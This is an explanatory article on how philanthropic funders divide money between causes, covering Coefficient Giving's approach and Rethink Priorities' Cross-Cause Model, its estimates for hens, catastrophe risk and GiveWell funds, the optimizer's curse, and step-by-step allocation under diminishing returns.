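# Models for dividing philanthropic money between causes, and how to run one within a single cause

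## What an allocation model is and why funders build one

An allocation model is an explicit calculation that uses estimates and value judgements to divide a budget between options. An option can be anything a funder can give money to, such as a charity, a fund that makes grants to charities, or a type of intervention like vaccination. Some philanthropic funders use these models to decide how much to give to global health, to animal welfare and to the prevention of catastrophes. They call these broad groups of options cause areas, and usually define them by whom they help or what they prevent. The most developed public model comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism, a movement of people who look for the uses of money and time that do the most good.

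Suppose a donor with $100,000 is choosing between malaria nets, campaigns to persuade egg producers to stop caging hens, and pandemic prevention. The cost of saving a life with nets is fairly well known. Marcus Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, puts it at $3,000 to $5,000 through the Against Malaria Foundation. The case for the hen campaigns rests on the number of animals involved, since farmers raise and slaughter roughly ten times as many land animals each year as there are people. Pandemic prevention could do more good in expectation than either, if it has any effect.

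An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Suppose $100,000 spent on nets saves 25 lives, or 1,000 years of human life at 40 years each. The same sum spent on a cage-free campaign spares hens 200,000 years in cages. Spending it on pandemic prevention gives a one-in-a-million chance of stopping an outbreak that would kill 50 million people, a loss of 2 billion years of life. The table scores the three options, in human life-years, under three sets of values.

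| Values | Nets | Cage-free campaign | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans count; tiny chances count in full | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A hen-year out of a cage counts as 0.05 of a human life-year; tiny chances count in full | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Only humans count; chances below one in 100,000 count for nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same facts but has a different winner, so better data on nets would not help the donor choose between rows. The donor can give each row a probability of being right, say 0.5 for the first, 0.2 for the second and 0.3 for the third, but still needs a rule for turning those probabilities into an allocation. One rule is to average the scores with those weights, which yields 1,000 for nets, 2,000 for the hen campaign and 1,400 for pandemic prevention. If returns stay constant, all the money then goes to the hen campaign, although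 the donor thinks there is an 80% chance that hens count for nothing. Another rule is to give each row a share of the money equal to its probability, which puts $50,000 into pandemic prevention, $30,000 into nets and $20,000 into the hen campaign. The allocation therefore depends on facts, value judgements and a rule for disagreement, and a change in any of them can redirect all the money.

### The basic terms

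The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 billion life-years has an expected value of 2,000 life-years.

Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good that the next dollar does, and average cost-effectiveness is the good per dollar already spent. A charity that has finished distributing bed nets in the districts worst hit by malaria may have saved lives at an average of $4,000 each but need $8,000 to save the next one. A donor deciding where to give today should use the $8,000 figure.

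Empirical uncertainty is doubt about facts, such as whether egg companies will keep their cage-free pledges. Moral uncertainty is doubt about what matters, such as how much weight to give a hen's suffering relative to a child's life, and inspecting farms can't resolve it.

A worldview is a set of moral weights, an attitude to risk and beliefs about the future that together give each option one score. Each row of the table is a very simple worldview. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, like the 0.2 that the donor gave to the view that hens count. The credences in a set of rival worldviews add up to 1.

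### Causes first, projects second

Few funders do this arithmetic across causes. Funders in effective altruism usually first divide their money between cause areas using three rough tests: how large the problem is (scale), how far money can reduce it (tractability) and how little attention it gets from others (neglectedness). Specialists then search within each area for the most cost-effective projects by that area's own measures.

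Working this way has several advantages. Specialists know their field, and malaria researchers can run trials and compare results in a single unit. Funders can also avoid some hard moral questions. Someone comparing two hen campaigns doesn't need to decide how much a hen matters, because the same weight applies to both. *Or on the types of prioritization, their strengths, pitfalls* adds a reason to rank causes before projects: people who go straight to projects may rank every neglected tropical disease they can think of and overlook an entire field, such as the risks from AI, because no project in it comes to mind.

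But the moral question that no longer arises in the second step remains in the first, where the tools are least precise. Rethink Priorities (2026) objects that a cause area lumps together projects that differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, in timing and in the risk of having no effect or doing harm. A funder who judges only the area can reject a good project or fund a poor one. Shares based on past averages also become outdated as funders take up the best opportunities in an area.

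Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation effort in 2025 went into comparing options across causes. *Or on the types of prioritization, their strengths, pitfalls* bases this estimate on staff time at ten organisations. It counts the equivalent of 198.1 full-time researchers ranking projects within a cause, 19.5 ranking causes, and 3.95 ranking projects across causes. Rethink Priorities employed 3.3 of those 3.95.

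The exact percentages depend on how one sorts people. The count puts all five researchers at 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, within a cause because that organisation had announced a turn to AI. A finer list of causes that separated farmed from wild animals would move some work from the first group to the second. Reclassifying those researchers or using the finer list would not raise the cross-cause share far above 2%. Whether the share is too low is a separate question, and Rethink Priorities has a stake in the answer because it does most of the cross-cause work and relies on donations to pay for it.

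### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* suggests that it follows the two steps, selecting causes and then trying to maximise cost-effectiveness within them. It uses a more exact method than most funders for part of that task, but has chosen not to use one for the rest.

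The exact part covers global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit of value as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Equal percentage gains in income count equally, so $1 for someone on $500 a year is worth 100 units. A year of healthy life is worth 100,000 units. Staff divide a grant's expected value in these units by its cost and compare the result with a minimum called the bar. If one area has more grants above the bar than its budget can cover, while staff struggle to find any in another, moving money from the second to the first does more good. Moving money stops helping once the last dollar spent in each area does about the same amount of good. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

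Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the largest recent case. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years. It also cut its own bar from about 2,000 units per dollar to about 1,000, so it would now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, up from $50. By its conversion, a bar of 1,000 equals 4.5 in GiveWell's units, below GiveWell's own bar of 6. The weakest grant that GiveWell would recommend therefore looked better than the weakest that Coefficient Giving would make itself, which was a reason to fund GiveWell's recommendations.

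That conversion is shaky, even though the two organisations share most of their methods and work on the same kind of problem. In 2025 they compared their scores for a sample of each other's grants, as reported in Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's grants scored about three times as high under its own framework as under GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave both sides equal weight and raised its correction factor from 1.18 to 1.6. With the old factor, its new bar would have converted to about 6, and the gap between the two funders would have disappeared.

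Coefficient Giving divides money among broader moral outlooks, which it calls worldviews, according to how credible it finds each one overall, without using a common unit to compare them. *Worldview Diversification* names the four that guide its grants: one centred on measurable gains in human health and wellbeing, one on preventing global catastrophes, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving uses "worldview" more loosely than an allocation model does, since its worldviews also cover theories of change (the steps by which work is supposed to bring about its benefit) and the kinds of evidence that count.

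Coefficient Giving raises an objection to its own practice of dividing money between worldviews. An investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock, and a philanthropist has even less reason to spread bets, because there is no charitable equivalent of going bankrupt. Its main reply is that the worldviews may lack any shared scale, in which case nobody can say on neutral grounds which offers the most. It admits that this position is controversial in philosophy. A second reply doesn't depend on that position. Each worldview has a limited stock of excellent opportunities, so a very large funder that backed only one would end up funding mediocre projects there while excellent ones elsewhere went without. This second argument is stronger for a funder of this size, but it gives small donors little reason to diversify, and Coefficient Giving itself thinks they can sensibly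 stay within a single area.

Recent growth in funding has made these choices somewhat easier. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, grants for AI safety rose to $351 million in 2025 and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, the same year as the $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes. In his March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described equalising returns "within and sometimes across cause areas" as its historical practice. He wrote that budget trade-offs between worldviews remain, but that more attention should now go to building organisations worth funding. Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to have a precise formula for balancing its worldviews, so an outsider cannot recompute the totals from stated inputs or work out how much they would change if animals counted for twice as much.

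### From rankings to a fund

Rethink Priorities says the main reason to build an explicit model is to be able to run that kind of test. Without a model, a funder has to keep moral weights, attitudes to risk and dozens of estimates in mind and apply them consistently to every option, which nobody can do. People instead rely on whatever is most salient, and end up dividing the money in a way that even they cannot fully explain. Davis adds that a funder who declines to weigh a chicken against a child has still implicitly chosen a weight. These are persuasive reasons to write assumptions down, but they are not evidence that the resulting numbers are good, and Davis expects the model to be wrong in ways his team has yet to find.

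Rethink Priorities developed its present model in stages. Its Moral Weight Project compared different species' capacities for welfare. Its 2023 Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model could rank interventions by expected value or risk-adjusted value, but a ranking doesn't show how to divide a budget. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this limitation in 2024 when it introduced two prototypes to address it. The Portfolio Builder calculates how to divide a gift based on its size, the donor's attitude to risk and assumptions about the interventions, including how their returns change with funding. The Moral Parliament Tool represents different moral views as imaginary delegates and settles their disagreements by one of several voting procedures. Both prototypes treat the donor as acting alone, although other people's giving can change where a gift does the most good.

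The Cross-Cause Model builds on all of this work. Rethink Priorities launched it on 20 May 2026, together with a quiz called Donor Compass, which runs a user's own values through the model, and the Cross-Cause Fund, which spends real money on the model's output. The fund pools donations and passes them on, without a fee, to eight other funds:

- for global health and development, the GiveWell All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund;
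- for animal welfare, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds of the Navigation Fund, one for farm animals in general and one for cage-free campaigns;
- for global catastrophic risks, Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Frontier AI Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity.

All eight had to be funds that Rethink Priorities trusted and for which it could find or model cost-effectiveness data. A cause's absence from the eight therefore doesn't mean that Rethink Priorities judged it less worth funding. Climate change and the protection of democracy are missing for now, and "digital minds and AI welfare" was on the launch list of longer-term additions. Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, and has done paid research for GiveWell.

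Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first distribution came to more than $700,000. It followed the split that Rethink Priorities publishes on its website, which the model computes for an assumed budget of $200 million, well over two hundred times as much. The fund has so far moved little money by the standards of the field, and it is likelier to have influence through larger donors who adopt the model or dispute it.

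In a comment under Rethink Priorities' announcement, Nick Laing praised the work but worried about who had done it. Going by a chatbot's summary of the team's published work, he wrote that half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animals and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He argued that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needs a team with more varied starting opinions. Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had begun in global health research, and that critics should point to particular inputs they think are wrong. Publication lets critics do that for a prominent input such as the moral weight of a chicken, but few outsiders will ever check hundreds of small decisions. Davis also said he wished other groups would build rival models. Comparing independent models would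 expose a slant more reliably than counting researchers' backgrounds.

The Cross-Cause Model has changed since its launch. In the current version, set out in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it works in four steps:

1. Estimate. Researchers simulate what each fund achieves per dollar, thousands to millions of times, in units that suit its work, such as years of chicken suffering averted.
2. Define worldviews. The user sets the moral weights, attitude to risk and beliefs about the future that make up each worldview, and gives each worldview a credence.
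3. Score. The model applies each worldview to each fund's range of simulated results and reduces that range to a single number.
4. Aggregate. Six methods of combining worldviews (nine at launch), bargaining among them, each divide the whole budget in steps of $2 million, and a fund's marginal cost-effectiveness falls as money reaches it. The final allocation is the average of the six results, weighted by the user's credence in each method.

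## Estimating what each option achieves per dollar

Estimation starts with choosing what to compare. Coefficient Giving compares whole causes before it looks at grants. The Cross-Cause Model compares funds, and Rethink Priorities gave three reasons for this at the model's launch: many donors already give through funds, fund managers vet individual projects, and Rethink Priorities doesn't have the staff to assess a wide range of projects itself. Funds are also specific enough to have data, because their managers can say what they would do with another $10 million, which nobody can say for "animal welfare" as a whole.

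Rethink Priorities estimates what each fund achieves per dollar from the interventions it expects the fund to support, based on past grants and future plans. The drawback is that the fund's managers may later choose different interventions. The model also has no input for how much Rethink Priorities trusts a particular grantmaker's judgement.

Rethink Priorities used five criteria to choose the eight funds. It wanted funds it trusted, usable data, at least one fund in each of its three cause areas, and relevance to the decisions that early users were likely to face. The fifth criterion was legal, because an American public charity cannot support candidates for office. The list therefore excludes political giving. It also excludes areas that the team lacks the experience to vet, and it has no fund for research, including research that would reduce the model's uncertainties, such as further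 work on comparing the welfare of different species.

The data criterion favours subjects the modellers already know, so the menu partly reflects what Rethink Priorities had studied before. Laing pointed out that Rethink Priorities had done commissioned research on lead exposure before it selected the Lead Exposure Action Fund. Davis agreed and said the earlier work had counted in the fund's favour because it let the team model lead more accurately. That is a sensible reason, but a young field with no established fund and few past grants would fail the data and quality criteria whatever its merits.

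### A unit for each kind of benefit

Rethink Priorities keeps each fund's results in their own units until a later step, so a user can change a moral weight without rebuilding the estimates.

The three main units health funds use are a year of life saved, a year of disability or illness averted, and an income doubling, which is one person's income doubled for one year. A programme that raises ten people's incomes from $500 to $1,000 for a year therefore produces ten income doublings. The current version adds life-years "enabled", which are years lived by people born later.

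Researchers measure what animal funds achieve in years of suffering averted, counted separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates. They calibrate the unit so that a year of suffering is as severe as a year of human disability. How much a chicken's year counts relative to a person's then depends on the worldview.

Catastrophe funds produce expected life-years, as in the earlier pandemic example. The figure is far larger if it includes later generations who would never be born if the catastrophe happened.

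Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* lists some of the model's inputs, from a dataset dated 31 March 2026. For the GiveWell fund's life-saving work, the inputs are 11,706 life-years in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten years after that, 65 in the following eighty, and none later. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the scale as impact per $1 million, so the total is 13,006 life-years for that amount, or about $77 per life-year.

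GiveWell's own results offer a rough check. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and expects the money to save 86,000 lives, or about 200 lives per $1 million. Dividing 13,006 life-years among 200 people gives each of them 65 more years, which is believable for programmes that mostly protect small children. Two hundred people cannot live 11,706 years within five years, so to reach that high first number the model must count a child's whole remaining life in the period when the programme prevents the death.

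The model's agreement with GiveWell's totals is a problem because those totals are averages, and a donor needs the marginal figure. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered only grants that it scored at 8 times its benchmark or better (the bar was 6 by July 2026), while its average grant scored about 16 times. If the next dollar goes to a grant near the 2025 bar, an input based on the average is about double what it should be. Vasco Grilo, who has commented on the model at length, raised this point, and Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, replied that the team had used the average of GiveWell's 2025 grants and had quite possibly overstated the marginal value. Duffy said the team would study the question before making more grants, and declined to guess how a correction would change the allocation.

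### From uncertain inputs to a distribution

Few of the numbers behind an estimate are known exactly, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range of possible values, with a probability for each part of the range. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The distribution of results gives the average outcome and the chance of achieving nothing or doing harm.

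The 2023 cost-effectiveness model drew 150,000 samples for each input. It expressed everything in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), a standard health measure that counts the years people lose to early death and illness. For global health, Rethink Priorities took estimates from sources such as GiveWell and added a range of uncertainty around them. For animals, the model multiplied the size of a farmed population by the share a project would reach and by the improvement in each animal's welfare. It adjusted the result for the animal's probability of sentience and capacity for welfare, then divided by the cost. For existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something comparably bad, it simulated whether a disaster happened with and without the project.

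Rethink Priorities' 2023 model also simulated success and failure as events. For a campaign that would help 1,000 hens if it succeeded but had a 30% chance of failing, the model would record 1,000 hens in about 70% of its runs and zero in the rest. The average is 700, the same as multiplying 1,000 by 70%, but the simulation also shows the 30% chance that the money is wasted, which matters to a cautious donor.

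The most striking lesson for its builders was how many samples are needed to account for rare, extreme results. When they allowed for a long future, the average for existential-risk projects switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 samples to the next, and it took billions of samples to stabilize. For example, suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a trillion life-years and otherwise does nothing, so its true expected value is 1 million life-years. In 86% of runs with 150,000 samples, the success never comes up and the estimate is zero. If it comes up once, the estimate is 6.7 million.

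Most of the variation came from how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space. Any chance of fast expansion, however small, gave these projects enormous expected value. The default settings avoided this problem by counting only the first thousand years. But much of the value of ordinary, short-term projects also came from rare combinations of extreme inputs. The upper limit a modeller sets on an input can therefore matter more than the middle of its range, and it often has the least evidence behind it.

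The model also drew each input independently, so it couldn't represent links between them. According to Rethink Priorities, if projects to reduce existential risk were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly, their expected value might become massively negative. Nobody has shown that this link exists. Rethink Priorities called the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons.

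Rethink Priorities now runs thousands to millions of simulations for each fund, but the 2023 model needed billions for a long future. Averages for the catastrophe funds could therefore be unstable if their results vary as widely as that model's did. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, most inputs are still single numbers, and the team plans to replace more of them with distributions.

### Hens per dollar

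One contributor to the discussion of the 2023 model under *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* suggested that estimates for animals would improve if they started from the number of animals each campaign affects instead of from total populations. The Cross-Cause Model's estimate for cage-free campaigns does start from the number of animals affected. Duffy explained the calculation in reply to a question from Grilo, under Rethink Priorities' report on the fund's first distribution.

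The team had two figures for The Humane League, a charity that presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the League's cage-free work in 2025 affected between 2 and 44 hens per dollar, with a best guess of 11. The League reported freeing 2 hens per dollar between 2015 and 2024.

The League's figure didn't account for bringing reforms forward. Rethink Priorities assumed that including this effect would multiply the number of hens by 6 to 15, presumably because farms replace their flocks regularly, so an earlier reform spares several flocks. That raises the estimate from 2 hens to between 12 and 30. The team then cut the result by 70%, to between 3.6 and 9 hens, because a dollar in 2026 probably achieves much less than the average dollar of the previous decade.

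For the other estimate, the team fitted a log-normal curve to the range from 2 to 44. Because a log-normal curve has a long upper tail, its mean was 14, above the evaluator's best guess of 11. The team gave the two estimates equal weight and got about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. The published methodology originally gave the top of the range as 22, a typing error that Duffy found while answering Grilo and then corrected.

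The calculation contains at least seven judgements:

- One charity's record can stand in for the cage-free work that the funds will support.
- A log-normal curve describes the evaluator's range.
- Bringing reforms forward multiplies the League's figure by 6 to 15.
- Falling returns justify a 70% cut, which Duffy called a rough guess.
- The evaluator's figure needs no such cut.
- The two estimates deserve equal weight.
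- Their errors are independent. Duffy warned that they may not be, in which case the final range is too narrow.

Grilo disputed two of these. He argued that a campaign achieves only half the benefit if it brings forward the end of a company's transition to cage-free eggs but not the start. He also argued that the evaluator's figure is itself an average for 2025 and should also be cut, though by less than 70%. Duffy agreed that the marginal figure is the important one, but had found no good estimate of it.

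The table shows how much some of these choices matter. It uses simple arithmetic on central values rather than a full simulation. The central values are 14 hens for the evaluator's estimate and 6.3 for the adjusted figure from the League.

| Change | Hens per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| Use the evaluator's best guess of 11 | 8.7 |
| Cut the evaluator's figure by 35% | 7.7 |
| Halve the benefit of bringing reforms forward | 8.6 |
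| Make all three of these changes | 5.2 |
| Cut the League's figure by 50% instead of 70% | 12.3 |

Reasonable changes can halve the estimate or raise it by a fifth. Duffy thought the first version was good enough because other factors matter more to the fund's allocation. One of these is probably the weight given to a hen's suffering relative to a person's. Converting 10 hens per dollar into years of suffering averted also requires estimating how long each hen lives outside a cage and how much better her life is there.

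### A dangerous century and a safe future

The estimates for catastrophe funds depend on assumptions about the whole future. Duffy says the model largely adopts the "time of perils" view, which holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that the yearly risk of extinction will fall if it survives. The value of the future is then the sum, over all future years, of the value of civilisation in that year multiplied by the probability of surviving until then. A grant that lowers the risk for only a few decades raises the probability of reaching every later year, so its estimated value includes a share of the value of all those years.

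Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 20% and a grant lowers it by one hundredth of a percentage point. Suppose also that 10 billion people are alive at any time, which makes a trillion life-years per century. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, humanity can expect about 1,000 centuries in total, provided it survives the first, and the grant is worth 100 billion life-years. If the risk instead stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect a total of five centuries if it survives this one, and the same grant is worth 500 million life-years. The assumption about later risk therefore changes the grant's value by a factor of 200.

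Duffy calls this structure a weakness of the model because it leaves out the possibility that risk stays flat, or that humanity passes through many dangerous periods with calmer ones between them. The team chose the time of perils partly because it keeps the sums manageable, and partly because the view is common among people who work on catastrophic risks and Rethink Priorities wanted to describe their field in terms they would accept as fair. But this choice also favours the field, because it makes the work more valuable than it would be in a future of constant danger.

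*How the Donor Compass model works* estimates the effects of existential-risk funds after year 500 at around 10³² life-years, compared with 13,006 for GiveWell. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would total 10¹⁹ life-years, so the estimate must include futures with populations far larger than Earth could hold. Two more inputs are weakly supported: how to split the total risk of extinction among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and how much any project reduces that risk. Rethink Priorities says that small changes in the split can shift significant parts of the allocation.

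### The dispute over soil animals

Grilo's most persistent criticism concerns animals that no campaign tries to help. Hens in barns need a different amount of feed from hens in cages, so farmers use a different area of cropland, which changes the number of ants, termites and other small animals in the soil. In *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites*, Grilo uses moral weights in line with Rethink Priorities' research on comparing species, and estimates that the effect on ants and termites alone may be much larger than the effect on the chickens. Grilo does not know whether the ants and termites have good or bad lives, or whether a reform helps or harms them overall, and concludes that nobody can say whether cage-free campaigns improve animal welfare.

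Duffy answered that the model leaves out all indirect effects of this kind. The team has no framework for estimating them comprehensively and equally across all interventions, and Duffy thought speculating about their effect on the recommendations would be irresponsible. Davis added that he wants to include them eventually, but without rewarding or penalising areas based on whether data exist, and without letting deeply uncertain side effects dominate every estimate.

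Grilo replied that the model already includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain, and that wide distributions could represent doubt about soil animals in the same way. Laing accepted the comparison but concluded that he would model neither. Duffy defended treating the two differently, arguing that researchers have published frameworks for valuing reductions in existential risk, and that people at least broadly agree that the end of civilisation would be bad. People do not similarly agree on whether more soil animals would be good or bad.

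The reply about equal treatment is the stronger part of the defence. Malaria nets also affect land use, because the people they save eat food, so adding soil animals to the hen estimate alone would distort the comparison. The appeal to agreement is weaker, because people can agree that extinction is bad and still not know whether a particular grant makes it less likely. Leaving soil animals out also treats the effect on them as zero, which is a strong assumption for anyone who gives insects real moral weight. Rethink Priorities now lists indirect effects among its planned additions.

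### Adjusting for transformative AI

AI could change the value of almost everything in the model. A catastrophe might cut short the benefits of other work, or new technology might make a charity's methods pointless. At launch, Rethink Priorities allowed for this by reducing the score of every fund that does not work on AI risk. Davis said the reduction was 40%, a figure he chose using his own judgement after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it, and hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a structured panel of experts.

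A uniform cut doesn't change how most funds compare with each other. If two funds score 100 and 50, a 40% cut takes them to 60 and 30, and the first is still twice as good. Only the AI fund improves relative to the others. But nets that prevent deaths next year are less exposed to a transformation in the 2030s than a reform that companies will complete in ten years. In the comments, Chris suggested that specialists in biological risks could adapt to such a transformation more easily than animal campaigners. Davis found this plausible. He added that some AI catastrophes would involve biology and that stocks of protective equipment might help against those too, so biosecurity and nuclear work might need their own cuts.

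The current version replaces the uniform cut with a multiplier for each fund. A multiplier of 0.7 means AI developments lower the fund's expected cost-effectiveness by 30%, and one of 1.2 means they raise it by 20%, perhaps by speeding up research. Rethink Priorities uses a separate calculation to account for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short. The multiplier is a fixed input for the Cross-Cause Fund and is the same under every worldview, whereas the original design tied the cut to each worldview's belief in a near-term AI catastrophe.

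The new method no longer assumes that AI affects nets, hens and vaccines equally, although each multiplier is still a guess. The problem Davis raised about the original cut also remains. A single multiplier cannot distinguish a fund that will certainly achieve 40% less from one with a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Both have the same expected value, but a cautious donor would treat them differently.

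### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten charities each help exactly 10 people per $1,000, and an evaluator's estimates are typically off by 5 people in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be nearly 18 on average. A donor who picks that charity will be disappointed, because it ranked first by chance. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It is worst where estimates are noisiest, since those estimates produce the most extreme scores.

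The standard correction combines each estimate with a prior, which is a view of how good options of this kind usually are. When both the prior and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula is:

corrected estimate = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the typical spread. As an estimate gets less precise, k falls from near 1, where the estimate hardly moves, to near 0, where it shrinks almost all the way to the prior.

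Suppose similar charities help 10 people per $1,000 on average, with a spread of 5. Charity A has an estimate of 20 with a typical error of 2, so k is 25 ÷ 29, or 0.86, and the corrected figure is 18.6. Charity B has an estimate of 40 with a typical error of 20, so k is 25 ÷ 425, or 0.06, and the corrected figure is 11.8. The correction puts A well ahead of B, even though B's original estimate was twice as high.

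The correction needs a prior, and for catastrophe funds the answer can depend mainly on which prior is chosen. When values range over many powers of ten, modellers usually apply the formula to logarithms. For example, an estimate might be 10³² life-years but could easily be wrong by a factor of 10¹⁰ in either direction, and the prior might be centred on 10,000 life-years. If the prior has a spread of one power of ten, the corrected expected value is about 260,000 life-years. If the spread is three powers of ten, the corrected value is more than 10¹⁵. Nobody has a record of past efforts to prevent extinction that would show which spread to use.

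Duffy has suggested that a later version might apply this kind of correction to the catastrophe funds, with a separate discount for each future year because uncertainty grows further into the future. For now, worldviews that give less weight to extreme results partly serve the same purpose. Rethink Priorities also adjusts for differences in how self-critical the funds' own figures are, so that cautious funds do not lose money to funds that overstate their results. It admits that these adjustments are subjective.

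## Dividing a budget when returns diminish

To divide $200 million, a model has to estimate what each fund would achieve with its next $50 million, as well as with its next dollar. Funds usually achieve less per dollar as they receive more, because sensible grantmakers pay for their best projects first. A cage-free campaign, for instance, starts with the companies most likely to give in, and later money goes to companies that resist harder. So the best fund for the first million dollars may be a poor choice for the hundredth million, because by then a fund that started out slightly less effective would achieve more with the money.

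A returns curve shows the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. For the launch version of the Cross-Cause Model, Rethink Priorities drew a curve for each fund using its own assessments and input from outside experts and the fund's managers. It also stays in contact with the managers to ask how recent grants have changed the value of further money and who else is funding work in the field.

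In an older example of the estimates managers can supply, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) expected to find $3 million to $6 million of valuable grants that year. It held about $2.3 million, so it could use another $0.7 million to $3.7 million. After allowing for donations it expected to receive anyway, it put the gap at between nothing and $2.3 million, with a median guess of $500,000. These figures suggest roughly where good grants run out, but not how fast the value falls before that point, which a curve also needs.

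### The equal-margins rule

The rule of equal marginal returns, which Coefficient Giving uses within global health, applies to any set of options whose results can be measured on the same scale. A budget does the most good when the last dollar given to each funded option achieves the same amount, and no unfunded option would achieve more with its first dollar.

The Cross-Cause Model approximates the rule by dividing its assumed budget of $200 million in 100 steps of $2 million. According to Rethink Priorities, each $2 million goes to the fund that scores best at that point, and that fund's score then falls by a factor taken from its returns curve. A fund gets no more money once its factor reaches zero.

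Suppose there are two funds and one worldview. Fund A starts at 10 units of good per dollar, and each $2 million it receives multiplies that value by 0.7. Fund B starts at 8, with a multiplier of 0.9.

| Step | Value per dollar in A | Value per dollar in B | Who gets the $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 7 | 7.2 | B |
| 4 | 7 | 6.48 | A |
| 5 | 4.9 | 6.48 | B |
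| 6 | 4.9 | 5.83 | B |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.25 | B |
| 8 | 4.9 | 4.72 | A |
| 9 | 3.43 | 4.72 | B |
| 10 | 3.43 | 4.25 | B |

A budget of $10 million runs out after step 5, with $4 million for A and $6 million for B. A budget of $20 million gives A $6 million and B $14 million. A's share is 100% of the first $2 million, 40% of $10 million and 30% of $20 million, and it keeps falling towards about 23% as the budget grows. No fixed percentage is right at every budget, which is why Rethink Priorities declines to publish a single ideal split for donors of all sizes.

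Choosing the fund that is best at each step gives the best possible total here, even though it ignores later steps. If every $2 million block from both funds were listed from most to least valuable, the best use of ten blocks would be the top ten. Because each fund's blocks get steadily less valuable, its best remaining block is always its next one, so the stepwise method takes blocks in the order they appear on the list.

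The argument fails if returns rise before they fall. Suppose fund C must spend its first $2 million on hiring a team, which achieves 1 unit per dollar, and its second $2 million then achieves 20 units per dollar. The full $4 million would average 10.5 units per dollar, better than anything A or B offers, but the stepwise method would give C nothing until the returns from A and B had both dropped below 1. The argument can also fail when funding one option changes the value of another, as when two projects need each other to succeed.

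Large steps cause a different error, because each step has to go entirely to one fund. Rethink Priorities has published a run of the real model in $10 million steps, using a worldview that counts only humans, includes the far future and is neutral about risk. A $10 million budget all goes to Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, even though the opening score of Longview's nuclear fund was only about 1% lower. With $2 million steps, the nuclear fund might well have received part of it. With a $100 million budget, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million, mostly in alternate rounds. In the example above, a single $10 million step would send everything to A and lose 28% of the achievable value.

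### The Portfolio Builder and its curves

The Portfolio Builder, the 2024 prototype, lets users see how the shape of the curves affects a division between global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Rethink Priorities gave it default, optimistic and pessimistic curves for each area, and users can also set their own. The curves are isoelastic, which means that a given percentage increase in spending always lowers the value of the next dollar by the same percentage:

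value of the next dollar = s ÷ x^η

Here x is the amount already spent, s sets the height of the curve, and η (eta) sets how fast returns fall. When η is 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. Returns are constant when η is 0 and rise when it is negative.

*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* gives a reason to expect this shape. If the quality of opportunities follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than the rest, then funding them from best to worst produces an isoelastic curve. The paper also reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375. With that η, doubling the spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by 58%.

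The one exception to the point about fixed percentages is when two options have isoelastic curves with the same η. Their marginal returns are then equal when their funding is in the ratio (s₁ ÷ s₂)^(1/η), whatever the budget. With an η of 0.375, an option that is twice as good as the other gets 86% of the money, and one that is ten times as good gets 99.8%.

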